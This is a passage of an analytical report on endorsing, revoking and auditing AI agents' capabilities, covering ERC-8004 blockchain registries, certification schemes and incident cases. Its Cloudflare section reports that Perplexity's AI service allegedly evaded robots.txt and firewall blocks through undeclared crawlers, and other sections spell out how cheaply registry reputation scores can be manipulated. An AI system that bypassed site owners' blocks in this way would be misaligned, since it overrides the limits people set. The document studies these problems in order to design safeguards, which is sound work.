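Even then, customers would be safe only once they stopped accepting the old algorithm, because a forger can keep using it while a gateway accepts both. The gateway would have to reject every signature made with the old algorithm, whatever its date, since a forger can choose any date. This makes the change harder than DigiCert's revocation, where browsers could go on working as before. Five-minute tokens would make genuine signatures easy to replace but would not stop forged ones.

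New signatures would not require new tests if the laboratory had reliable records of the old results and kept the original test dates.

New algorithms can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any production system. An endorsement format should therefore let the laboratory change algorithms again, and the customer's gateway should decide which ones to accept.

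### Why capabilities are harder to recheck

Web certificates can have short lifetimes because an authority can check control of a domain within seconds and without human involvement. The authority generates a random value, the site's software publishes it, and the authority looks it up. The result is yes or no. New random values are trivial to generate, so the authority can repeat the check as often as it likes.

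The invoice agent would need about 50 minutes to read 1,000 test invoices at 20 a minute. That is manageable, but someone also has to collect invoices the operator hasn't seen and work out the correct answers, and the result is still only an estimate.

Replacing a withdrawn endorsement is also harder than replacing a revoked certificate. Most of DigiCert's customers still controlled their domains, so they could get a new certificate once they repeated the check correctly. An agent that lost its endorsement because it misreads 20% of invoices will probably fail again until its operator finds and fixes the cause.

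If the laboratory adopted the 47-day limit and ran a new test each time, it would test the invoice agent about eight times a year and need nearly 8,000 new invoices with verified answers annually. With six-day endorsements, it would need about 61,000. The laboratory could reasonably renew its signatures automatically, as the web does with certificates, but could not reasonably do the same with its tests.

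## What blockchain registries of agents record in practice

Chrome could keep accepting Entrust's older certificates because public logs showed when Entrust had issued them. A blockchain can provide a similar public record of agent endorsements. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities registered on blockchains by October 2026. So far the entries are mostly names, self-descriptions and ratings from strangers, which are better evidence of how people use open registries than of what the agents can do.

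### What goes on the chain and what stays off it

A blockchain is a database stored as identical copies on many computers. The computers agree on the order of changes, and each carries out every change itself. Programs called smart contracts set the rules, such as who may alter which entry. Because every computer repeats the work, anyone who writes to the database pays a fee that rises with the computing and storage used.

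Registries keep long documents off the chain because of the fees for storing data there. For the invoice agent, the chain might hold a web address and a hash of the laboratory's endorsement, while an ordinary server holds the endorsement itself and the test report. If the server disappeared, nobody could recover the documents from the hash.

The files that describe registered agents are often missing. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, tried to open these files for the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum under the ERC-8004 standard. Only 2,144 agents had a file address, and 72 of those addresses returned a file that Liu's program could read. Most of the others led to web pages, error messages or nothing. When Liu went back to archive the 72 files, two were no longer available.

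### The three registries of ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Its contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It defines three registries:

| Registry | What it stores | Who can write |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner and the address of a file describing it | Anyone can register an agent, and its owner or operators can change the file address |
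| Reputation | A number, up to two labels and a mark if the reviewer has revoked the record | Any account except the agent's owner and operators |
| Validation | A verdict on a piece of the agent's work, and who gave it | The validator that the agent's owner or operator has asked |

Descriptions of the standard differ because its rules have changed. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required agents to authorize each client's feedback in advance and kept the rating itself in a file that the client hosted. A later revision on Ethereum's standards site put a score from 0 to 100 on the chain but still required the agent's signed permission. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the contracts now in use no longer require permission or limit scores to that scale. A reviewer can post any number from $-10^{38}$ to $10^{38}$.

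Removing the requirement that an agent approve its reviewers helps independent endorsers, because an agent could otherwise exclude a laboratory that might criticize it. It also allows anyone who can pay the fee to review the agent.

An identity in the registry is a token that its owner can sell or give away, and feedback stays with the agent's number after a transfer. Someone could therefore buy a well-rated agent and install a worse model. Liu counted 1,961 transfers involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents. Many transfers are probably harmless, since some platforms register agents and then hand them to customers. One account, which Xiong and colleagues link to the platform Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 agents. Still, an endorsement that named only the registry number, not the agent's key and configuration, would carry over to a new owner.

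None of the registries grants permission to do anything. In the standard's public discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, a developer of payment software reported that the standard helped identify agents, but a separate enforcement point was still needed to control whether they could spend money.

### Revoking a record without deleting it

Only the reviewer who posted feedback can revoke it. When they do, the contract marks the record as revoked and leaves it out of averages, but the original remains readable. Anyone else, including the agent's operator, can only attach a response. If the laboratory posted a score of 97 for the invoice agent in March and revoked it in June, a customer could later see both the score and its withdrawal. Liu found no revocations among 980 feedback records, so there is little evidence of how people use the feature.

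These feedback records have no expiry date. The laboratory's score of 97 would still count after its endorsement ends on 15 September, unless the laboratory revoked the score.

The Ethereum Attestation Service, a separate set of contracts for publishing signed statements, would suit the laboratory better. Its attestations can carry an expiry time, and the issuer decides when creating an attestation whether it can be revoked. As with feedback, a revoked attestation is marked as revoked but stays on the chain, so a relying party has to check both its revocation status and its expiry time. An issuer that made an attestation irrevocable could not withdraw it even after discovering that the test was faulty.

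In the revision on Ethereum's site, the validation registry lets a validator answer the same request more than once, so a laboratory could lower its verdict from 100 to 0. The operator has to make the original request but can't block a later answer.

### What the laboratory would gain and pay

The main gain is a public history, so the laboratory couldn't quietly backdate an endorsement or hide a withdrawal. A customer investigating a wrong payment could check whether the endorsement was still in force when the agent read the invoice.

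A blockchain registry also has no single status server that can fail or be attacked. Relying parties can check the latest state of the chain to see whether the laboratory has revoked the endorsement, even if the laboratory's computers are down. With a status list held off the chain, they have to wait for the laboratory to sign each new edition.

Fees are small for a single record but add up when records are frequent. Xiong and colleagues found that posting one feedback record cost a median of $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base, an Ethereum-compatible blockchain. If renewing an endorsement cost the same, renewing it every five minutes would cost about $5,800 a year per agent on Ethereum and $280 on Base. A blockchain therefore suits long-lived certificates and their revocations better than short-lived tokens.

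A revocation also takes time to appear. Ethereum adds a block of changes about every 12 seconds, long enough for the invoice agent to make four calls. A block becomes final only after about 15 minutes, and until then the network could in principle replace it. A cautious customer could refuse the agent as soon as a revocation appeared, but wait until a new endorsement was final before relying on it.

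Permanent records have drawbacks as well as benefits. If the laboratory revokes the wrong agent's endorsement, it can issue a new one, but the mistaken revocation stays public. Any confidential details in a record also stay public.

Many relying parties will use a company's index instead of reading the chain themselves, and the index can be out of date or incomplete. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the counts in *The Web4 Agent Economy* from a public index on 3 August. The index listed 29,172 agents on Ethereum, although Xiong and colleagues had found 32,343 in the chain's own records in May. For BNB Smart Chain, another compatible blockchain, the index listed 11,705 feedback records, while the chain had held 29,444 in May. These chains don't delete records, so the index had probably missed some or filtered them out. A customer who relied on it might also miss a revocation.

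### Three chains up to 13 May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch until 13 May 2026. That came to 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no file address | 53% | 9% | 37% |
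| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

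Even among the 3% to 15% of agents with a valid file and a declared service, some may not work. The study's abstract describes the services as live, but its classification requires only that an agent's file list a service.

Most registrations on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, but few contained specific information. The same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appeared for 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that chain. It includes no operation, conditions or standard that a laboratory could use in a test.

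Registration was also a poor sign of activity in the other 2026 studies. The 10,000 agents in Liu's sample all registered within 7.7 hours on launch day and belonged to only 394 wallets (blockchain accounts), ten of which held just over half of the agents. The sample is therefore a poor guide to later registrations. Jin and colleagues found 386,665 agents and 527,270 feedback records across 26 blockchains. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the agents but 2% of the feedback, while Base had 10% of the agents and 79% of the feedback.

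### Feedback without evidence of a transaction

A reviewer can attach to a feedback record a file that names a payment or a task. Xiong and colleagues counted a record as having evidence if its file named either one, without requiring proof that the claim was true. Almost no records met this standard.

The x402 protocol lets agents pay for services in USDC, a digital dollar. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment it uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The other reviewers may still have described real experiences, since they could have used a free service, paid in some other way or paid from a different wallet, but a relying party has no way to tell.

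The numbers are hard to compare because the same field can contain a rating out of 5, a rating out of 100, a yes or no, or an amount of money. On Base, 730 records with values above 100 had the label "revenues". Filtering by label doesn't always help, because on Ethereum the label "review" covers ratings on both the 5-point and the 100-point scale.

If the scores measured how well agents work, an agent registered on two chains should tend to get similar scores on both. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation for the 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base (0.05), or for the 28 with feedback on both Ethereum and Base (0.14). The second group is small, and nearly all the agents in the first scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, so a real relationship would be hard to detect. Still, these results provide no evidence that the scores measure a stable ability.

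### The price of a better score

The contract can report the average of an agent's feedback. Because it accepts enormous numbers, one record can move that average anywhere. For an agent with $n$ records averaging $m$, an attacker who wants an average of $\tau$ posts

$$v^* = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. A single record of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0.

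Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would prevent that trick, but the attacker could post several ratings of 100 instead. Raising the average to $\tau$ then takes

$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau - m}{100 - \tau} \right\rceil$$

ratings. On all three chains, the median agent would need only one to reach 90, largely because most agents have so few. Even an agent with 1,000 ratings averaging 85 would need only 500 more, which would cost about $1.35 on Base. Using the median instead of the average would help agents with many ratings, since an attacker would then need to control about half of them. It would do little for most of the agents in the study, because rated agents had only two to seven records on average.

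Xiong and colleagues compare these costs with what agents earn. Agents on Base with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the cost of moving a score. This shows that manipulation is cheap, but not that it is profitable, because changing an agent's score doesn't give the attacker the agent's earnings. The study didn't examine whether anyone lost money by relying on a false score.

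### How the shared-funding test works

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues looked at where their wallets got their first money. A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it some. The test has four steps:

1. Find the account that first sent currency to each reviewer's wallet.
2. Trace that account's own first funder, and so on back to the start of the chain.
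3. Leave out funders that are smart contracts.
4. Flag reviewers whose chains lead back to the same account, including across blockchains.

The test could flag unrelated people. Many people buy their first currency from an exchange, and an exchange may pay thousands of customers from one ordinary wallet. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts but describe no similar exclusion for exchanges. Tracing funders back several steps makes false matches more likely, because one exchange wallet near the start of many funding chains would link them all. A company that sets up wallets for its customers would link them in the same way.

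The study's own figures give some reason to treat the test's results with caution. On Base, 770 feedback records named a payment, and 713 of them came from reviewers the test flagged. At least 668 of the 770 referred to real payments into a shared escrow account, which holds a buyer's money until the work is done, so at least 611 records from flagged reviewers referred to real payments. Some operators may have paid themselves to create a history, but the test may also have flagged paying customers whose wallets a marketplace had funded.

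Checking for a shared funder can also miss coordinated reviewers, because an attacker could fund each wallet from a different source or through a smart contract. In a separate analysis, Xiong and colleagues found 80 wallets on Base that one operator had funded through a contract. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them then made no further transactions. This pattern is much stronger evidence of coordination than a shared funder alone.

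Some of the largest flagged groups also behaved in ways that support the finding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents. These records made up about three quarters of the chain's feedback, and 73% of them had a score of exactly 70. The purpose of the flagged feedback is less clear. On Ethereum, where some unflagged feedback remained, removing the flagged records lowered the median agent's score by 11 points, as expected if the reviewers were promoting agents, but on BNB Smart Chain it raised the median score by 9.1 points.

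Some coordinated reviewing is also legitimate. In Liu's data, one address wrote 645 of the 980 records, mostly automated checks of whether agents were online or trustworthy. The percentages in the table are best read as the share of reviewers with linked funding. Some of these reviewers, perhaps most, are fake customers, but nobody has checked a sample by hand.

### The missing validation registry

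The validation registry is the closest of the three registries to third-party endorsement, because a named outsider checks an agent's work and records a verdict. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry on the main network, where records and money are real, of any of the three chains, so their results provide no evidence on whether independent validation works.

Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* reports that, as of 26 April 2026, the validation registry ran only on test networks because a working group was still finishing the procedure for hardware attestation. The other two registries, for identity and reputation, have spread since then. 0G Labs (2026) announced that the official list of contracts had added its network on 11 June, with addresses for only those two registries. In August, Jin and colleagues counted 29 supported main networks, but they measured identities and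 feedback, not validation.

Some developers have prepared for validation. In the ERC-8004 thread, one described a system in which a worker deposits money before running a computation. Anyone can challenge the result for at least 24 hours, and the loser of a dispute forfeits a deposit. A program on a test network then writes 100 or 0 to the validation registry, with a link to a record in the Ethereum Attestation Service. Like replay, this checks whether the computation ran as agreed, but not whether the agent read the invoice correctly.

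Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a related proposal, would let verification companies post results to the validation registry. Its checks cover an agent's token, media, contract code, web application and wallet, but none measures how well the agent does its job. The checks produce a risk score from 0 to 100. A customer could see this score, but only the holder of the agent's wallet can see the detailed findings.

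*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling payments between agents, points out that the registry specifies where a validator's result goes but not how the validator must reach it. An early commenter in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, noted that a request identified the work only by a hash, so an agent might get an easier task validated than the one its customer cared about. The operator can also choose the validator and submit only its agent's best work. To guard against these problems with the invoice agent, the file behind the hash would have to describe all 1,000 test invoices, and the laboratory would have to choose them.

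### Leaving the scoring to outside services

ERC-8004 never presented the plain average as a trustworthy score. In the August 2025 draft, De Rossi and colleagues already expected scoring to happen mostly off the chain. The later revision on Ethereum's site said that results not filtered by reviewer were open to fake identities, and that the standard "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious". It anticipated that others would build services to judge the reviewers. The contract also requires anyone requesting an average to list the reviewers to include.

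An outside service can ignore suspicious reviewers, which reasonably addresses the complaint that one record can ruin an average. It does less to address the lack of evidence, because it can't tell from an empty record whether a customer ever used the agent. Xiong and colleagues recommend that each record refer to a payment or task that the contract can verify, and that each label have a fixed unit and range.

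A few outside services score agents. Helixa, which Xiong and colleagues mention, ignores the average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. A developer of another service, Assay Protocol, wrote in the *ERC-8004* thread that it posts a score to the reputation registry after each completed escrow payment. It had indexed 59 of the more than 40,000 agents on Base. Its scores go into the same registry as everyone else's, so they help only customers who know to filter for them.

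*AgentValve* instead limits how much money a false reputation can put at risk. Each participant sets a dollar limit on how much it trusts others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of such limits connects the buyer to the seller. If honest participants extend a total of $20 of trust to a group of fraudsters, the group can put at most $20 at risk at any one time, however many identities it creates. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. However, approving a payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, while the average x402 payment that Jin and colleagues measured on Base was $0.055. The method also doesn't show which agents do good work.

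The invoice laboratory could avoid most of these problems, because its customers don't need an average of strangers' opinions. Suppose the laboratory gives the agent a score of 97, and 40 strangers each give it 0. The overall average is about 2.4, but a customer who asks only for the laboratory's records still sees 97, however many fake reviews other accounts post. The customer would still need a reliable way to learn which blockchain address belongs to the laboratory, since anyone can open an account and use the laboratory's name.

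## Cases and rules of certifying bodies

A customer who relies on one named laboratory needs it to test carefully and to withdraw endorsements that are no longer true. There seems to be no well-documented case yet of an outside body withdrawing an endorsement of an AI agent's capability. The closest cases concern a company's conduct, websites' privacy practices and a chatbot's access to data.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity, 2025

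Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for millions of websites, keeps a list of "verified bots", automated visitors it has checked. The label endorses a bot's identity and conduct but not its capability. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, a bot on the list must identify itself honestly, for example with a digital signature. It must also behave acceptably, which includes obeying robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which parts of a site to leave alone.

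In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity, a company whose AI service answers questions by reading web pages. Site owners had complained that Perplexity still got their content after they blocked its two declared programs. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, describe how Cloudflare checked this:

1. It bought new domains that no search engine had indexed.
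2. It put a robots.txt file on each one forbidding all automated access, and blocked Perplexity's declared programs with firewall rules.
3. It asked Perplexity questions about the sites.

Perplexity answered with details of what was on the test sites. Corral and colleagues report that when Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared program, requests arrived from one that looked like Chrome on a Mac and used internet addresses outside Perplexity's published range. When Cloudflare blocked that program too, Perplexity's answers became less specific. In the same test, ChatGPT read the robots.txt file and stopped. It also stopped when Cloudflare removed the prohibition from the file and showed it a block page instead.

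In *Agents or Bots?* (2025), Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's findings. It argued that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is not crawling, and that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a cloud browser service. Cloudflare had counted 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day, while Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 a day through BrowserBase. If Perplexity is right, Cloudflare's count was at least 67 times too high. Cloudflare did not publish enough of its method for outsiders to settle the dispute.

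The reply doesn't explain how Perplexity could describe the test sites, though a few visits through BrowserBase might. A cloud browser would probably look like an ordinary browser anyway, so intent to deceive is harder to establish than the visits themselves. But the visits would still have bypassed the site owner's block, and bypassing it was the main ground for removal.

Cloudflare's default settings had exempted verified bots from blocking. Because Cloudflare runs both the list and the firewall, it could end the exemption everywhere itself, and sites that relied on the label didn't have to do anything. The invoice laboratory doesn't control its customers' gateways in this way.

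Removing the label could affect only the programs that had it. The disguised visitor never had the label, so Cloudflare had to write a separate rule to recognize and block that visitor.

Cloudflare investigated the complaint, ruled on it and carried out the removal. Its published rules describe no appeal against removal, and rejected applicants have to contact customer support to learn why. The July 2026 version of the rules lists one of Perplexity's programs as an example in an older category of AI assistants, but that doesn't establish that Cloudflare has verified the program again.

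Verification also no longer guarantees that an agent can access a site. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that from 15 September, pages with advertisements on new sites would by default block agents acting for users.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe sold websites a seal for their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seal helped visitors pick safe sites. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if

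$$P(\text{seal} \mid \text{trustworthy}) > P(\text{seal} \mid \text{untrustworthy})$$

That is, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have one. Edelman examined about half a million popular sites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs each site offered and checked for spyware.

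| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |

About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so the condition failed. Sites with forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways, and they might also be more likely to seek a seal. But when Edelman compared only such sites, those with the seal still did worse.

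The ratings did not measure what TRUSTe certified. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still comply with TRUSTe's rules, as long as its privacy policy allowed this. The comparison therefore shows that a visitor who took the seal as a general sign of safety would have been misled, but not that TRUSTe misapplied its rules. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

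Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. This is some evidence that TRUSTe checked applicants, but it doesn't show that TRUSTe kept checking them after certification.

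According to the FTC (2015), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, TRUSTe promised to recertify members every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe also misrepresented itself as a nonprofit. It settled for $200,000 and had to accept extra reporting duties for its children's privacy program. It did not admit wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

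TRUSTe's settlement payment comes to less than $200 per missed review. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports that advocacy groups called it far too low to deter future violations, while the FTC said it reflected "a significant portion" of what clients had paid for the missing reviews. If so, TRUSTe may have kept the rest of those fees. To deter skipped tests, a penalty has to exceed the gain from skipping them, and by a wide margin if they usually go unnoticed.

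BBBOnLine, which offered a competing seal, made stricter checks. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (1.0%) were untrustworthy, but the difference from other sites could be due to chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for the seal has the opposite sign, but it isn't statistically significant either. Careful checking may well produce a better seal, but these figures are weak evidence for that. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later stopped accepting new applicants.

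### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that gave Drift access to customers' accounts on other services, including the sales database Salesforce. These tokens were permissions. Nobody had endorsed anything about Drift by issuing them, but their theft in August 2025 is a well-dated example of late withdrawal:

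| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Intruders have access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub |
| 8 August | Earliest known misuse of the Salesforce tokens |
| 9 August | Misuse of tokens for Drift's email connection |
| 18 August | Last known date of the Salesforce thefts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google confirms the email theft and reports that it has revoked those tokens |

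The GitHub dates come from SecurityWeek (2025) and the others from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The Salesforce tokens remained usable for 12 days after their first known misuse, and the email tokens for up to 19. The known Salesforce thefts ended two days before the first revocation. Delivering the revocation faster would have made little difference to those thefts, because nobody had yet decided to revoke the tokens.

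The email tokens stayed valid longer because the first response was too narrow. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft, in its notice of 20 August, asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the stolen tokens. The thieves also had tokens for Slack, Microsoft Azure, OpenAI and many other services. Google didn't advise customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised until 28 August.

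Short lifetimes alone might not have helped either, because the revoked tokens included refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. A thief who has one can keep obtaining new access tokens. Similarly, if someone stole the credential that the invoice agent uses to renew its five-minute endorsement, the laboratory would have to revoke that credential as well as wait five minutes for the endorsement to expire.

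### Three sets of written rules

The EU's AI Act, the standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the private standard AIUC-1 all provide for certificates, but the certificates cover different things. Under the Act, notified bodies, which are testing organizations that a member state has designated, issue the certificates. The European Commission's *Article 44*, an online edition of that part of the Act, covers the validity and withdrawal of these certificates.

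ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems. The procedures for certifying against it come largely from ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015), the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed AIUC-1. Sensiba, which audits companies against AIUC-1, describes how it works, as does *AIUC-1 Certification* from Fin, which sells customer-service agents.

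| | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A high-risk AI system, and its provider's quality management | An organization's management of AI | An agent and the controls around it |
| Who checks | A notified body | A certification body | An outside auditor, whose report goes to AIUC for a decision |
| Longest validity | Five years for AI in regulated products, four for other listed uses | Three years, with an audit at least once a year | 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months |
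| Grounds for suspension or withdrawal | The system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it in time | Serious or persistent failure to meet the standard, or refusal of audits | Lack of the required quarterly tests |
| Who learns of it | The provider, national authorities and other notified bodies | The organization, and anyone who asks the certification body | Unclear |
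| Appeal | Must be available | Must be available, before people who did not make the decision | Unclear |

### What an EU certificate covers

EU certificates are the closest public-law equivalent of the laboratory's endorsement. A system must be accurate and robust, among other requirements, and a notified body that isn't satisfied with the provider's tests must run its own. The notified body also assesses the provider's quality management system, so the certificate covers the company's procedures as well as the system's performance. However, a pass doesn't necessarily give customers an error rate they can use.

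Few AI agents will need a certificate under the EU AI Act soon, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. *Article 44*, which governs certificates, is in Section 5 and already applies, although most of the requirements that a certificate would confirm do not.

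Even after those dates, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems for which the Act currently involves notified bodies. Makers of some regulated products can also avoid an outside assessment if they follow recognized standards in full. Systems already on the market come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except those meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. An agent that reads suppliers' invoices would probably fall outside these rules. But the European Union expects some agents to need assessment, since its new list of codes for what a notified body is competent to assess includes "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies.

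Extensions require a reassessment, but the first certificate, valid for four or five years, could outlast several generations of models. The Act reduces this risk by requiring audits of the provider's quality management. For systems assessed under the Act's own procedure, the notified body must also review changes that could affect compliance, but this safeguard works only if the provider knows about the change.

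Article 44 also favours correction over withdrawal. The notified body must act proportionately and give reasons, and the provider keeps the certificate if it fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. Article 44 gives no maximum for that deadline. If the laboratory followed the same rule and gave the invoice agent 30 days, the agent could make another 864,000 calls at 20 a minute. The laboratory could avoid this by suspending the endorsement while the operator works on a correction, which Article 44 seems to allow.

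### Management systems and agent tests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organization's procedures. Auditors check, for example, whether the company assesses the risks of its AI systems, assigns responsibility for them and corrects problems it finds. They don't measure how often a particular agent is wrong. The invoice company could hold the certificate while its agent misread 20% of invoices, as long as the company monitored the agent and responded as its procedures required. The certificate is still useful to a customer, because a company that follows such procedures is more likely to notice the errors and report them.

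AIUC-1 is closer to a test of the agent. According to Sensiba, which sells AIUC-1 audits, the auditor examines how the agent behaves under attack and in realistic conditions, including whether it makes things up, uses tools unsafely or leaks data. Sensiba says that the auditor also reviews production code, settings and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. It calls AIUC-1 the most technically grounded certification available for agents.

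AIUC-1 is best understood as a mixed certificate that covers an agent's safety and reliability as well as its operator's controls. It addresses risks that many agents share, so passing does not show that an agent can perform a particular operation to a stated level. An invoice agent might resist every hostile prompt and still confuse due dates with invoice dates. The standard also covers accountability and effects on society, for which documents may matter more than tests.

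Quarterly testing is much more frequent than the other schemes require, but an agent that deteriorated the day after a test could still run for about three months before the next one. At 20 calls a minute, it would make about 2.6 million calls in that time. Auditors sometimes find weaknesses that the operator fixes before certification, so a customer should ask whether the final tests covered the corrected version.

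The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has announced that companies in its public registry can show an AIUC-1 mark on their entries. A registry makes it easier to find out who holds a certificate. This one would work as a status list only if someone removed the mark promptly after a certificate was withdrawn and customers' gateways checked the registry.

### The auditors under the White House accord

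The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

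It isn't yet clear whether the auditors will approve anything or be able to withdraw approval. An auditor who reports on internal controls may have no certificate to revoke. The emphasis on controls suggests that the audits will resemble ISO/IEC 42001 audits more than tests of what each agent can do. Because the commitments are voluntary, an auditor's power to stop a company from using a system would have to come from a contract or a law.

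### Payment by the companies under test

In most of these schemes, the company seeking the certificate pays the certifier. Edelman points out that privacy seal issuers earned a fee for certifying a site and nothing for refusing one, and that strict standards discouraged renewals. ISO/IEC 17021-1 identifies this payment as a threat to impartiality and requires certification bodies to manage it, but it doesn't change who pays.

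Revocation makes the problem worse, because the endorser loses an existing customer and may have to defend its decision. Let $F$ be the future fees it would lose, $L$ the expected cost of a dispute, $q$ the chance that outsiders discover that it kept a bad endorsement in force, and $C$ the cost to it if they do. An endorser that cares only about money will revoke if

$$qC > F + L$$

Suppose revoking the endorsement would cost the invoice laboratory $20,000 in lost fees and an expected $30,000 in a dispute. If the chance of discovery is 5%, revoking would save the laboratory money only if exposure would cost it more than $1 million. At a 50% chance, that threshold would fall to $100,000. Customers can make discovery more likely by comparing the agent's actual error rate with the endorsed one and publishing what they find.

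A good reputation should make $C$ large, but Edelman argues that this protection can act slowly. If users judge a seal by the sites that had it years ago, an endorser can keep benefiting from its early, careful work for some time. Edelman's figures for TRUSTe fit this pattern. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman judged each site's earlier behaviour by its later behaviour, so the trend is approximate.

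The laboratory could reduce the conflict by charging for each test in advance, whatever the result, and by keeping the staff who decide on revocation away from sales. Customers could also pay for the tests jointly, though each would be tempted to let the others pay. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a different incentive, because it loses money by certifying a bad agent. AIUC, an underwriting company, could be in that position, but only for agents whose losses it bears. Even then, it would care about insured losses, which might not include a customer's cost of correcting misread invoices.

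### Liability on both sides

An endorser can make a mistake by revoking a sound endorsement or by keeping a false one. The operator is better placed to sue over the first mistake than its customers are over the second, because it has a contract with the endorser and can show which sales it lost. Customers may have no contract with the endorser, and their losses may be small and hard to trace to the endorsement. An operator can also go to court before a revocation takes effect, as a DigiCert customer did.

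In their terms, TRUSTe told users not to rely on its certifications at all, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability. Edelman suggests making certifying bodies liable if they fail to take reasonable care. This would make careless testing more expensive, but it could also raise fees and lead endorsers to avoid difficult agents. A standard of reasonable care seems better than automatic liability for every error, because even a well-run test of 1,000 invoices will sometimes pass an agent that should fail.

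The laboratory's contract could allow immediate suspension on stated evidence, such as a failed audit, and limit damages if the laboratory acted in good faith. The laboratory should remain liable for careless revocations, since an operator could lose most of its business over a scoring mistake. Publishing a precise reason would also limit the harm. "Suspended pending a retest" damages an operator less than an unexplained withdrawal, which customers might take as evidence of fraud.

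### Appeals and oversight

It would be sensible to keep the endorsement suspended during an appeal and set a short deadline for a ruling. Restoring it automatically would give the operator a reason to appeal every decision. Someone who didn't run the original test should check the scoring and, if the result is in doubt, test the agent on new invoices. If the laboratory was wrong, it should correct its public record as prominently as it announced the suspension.

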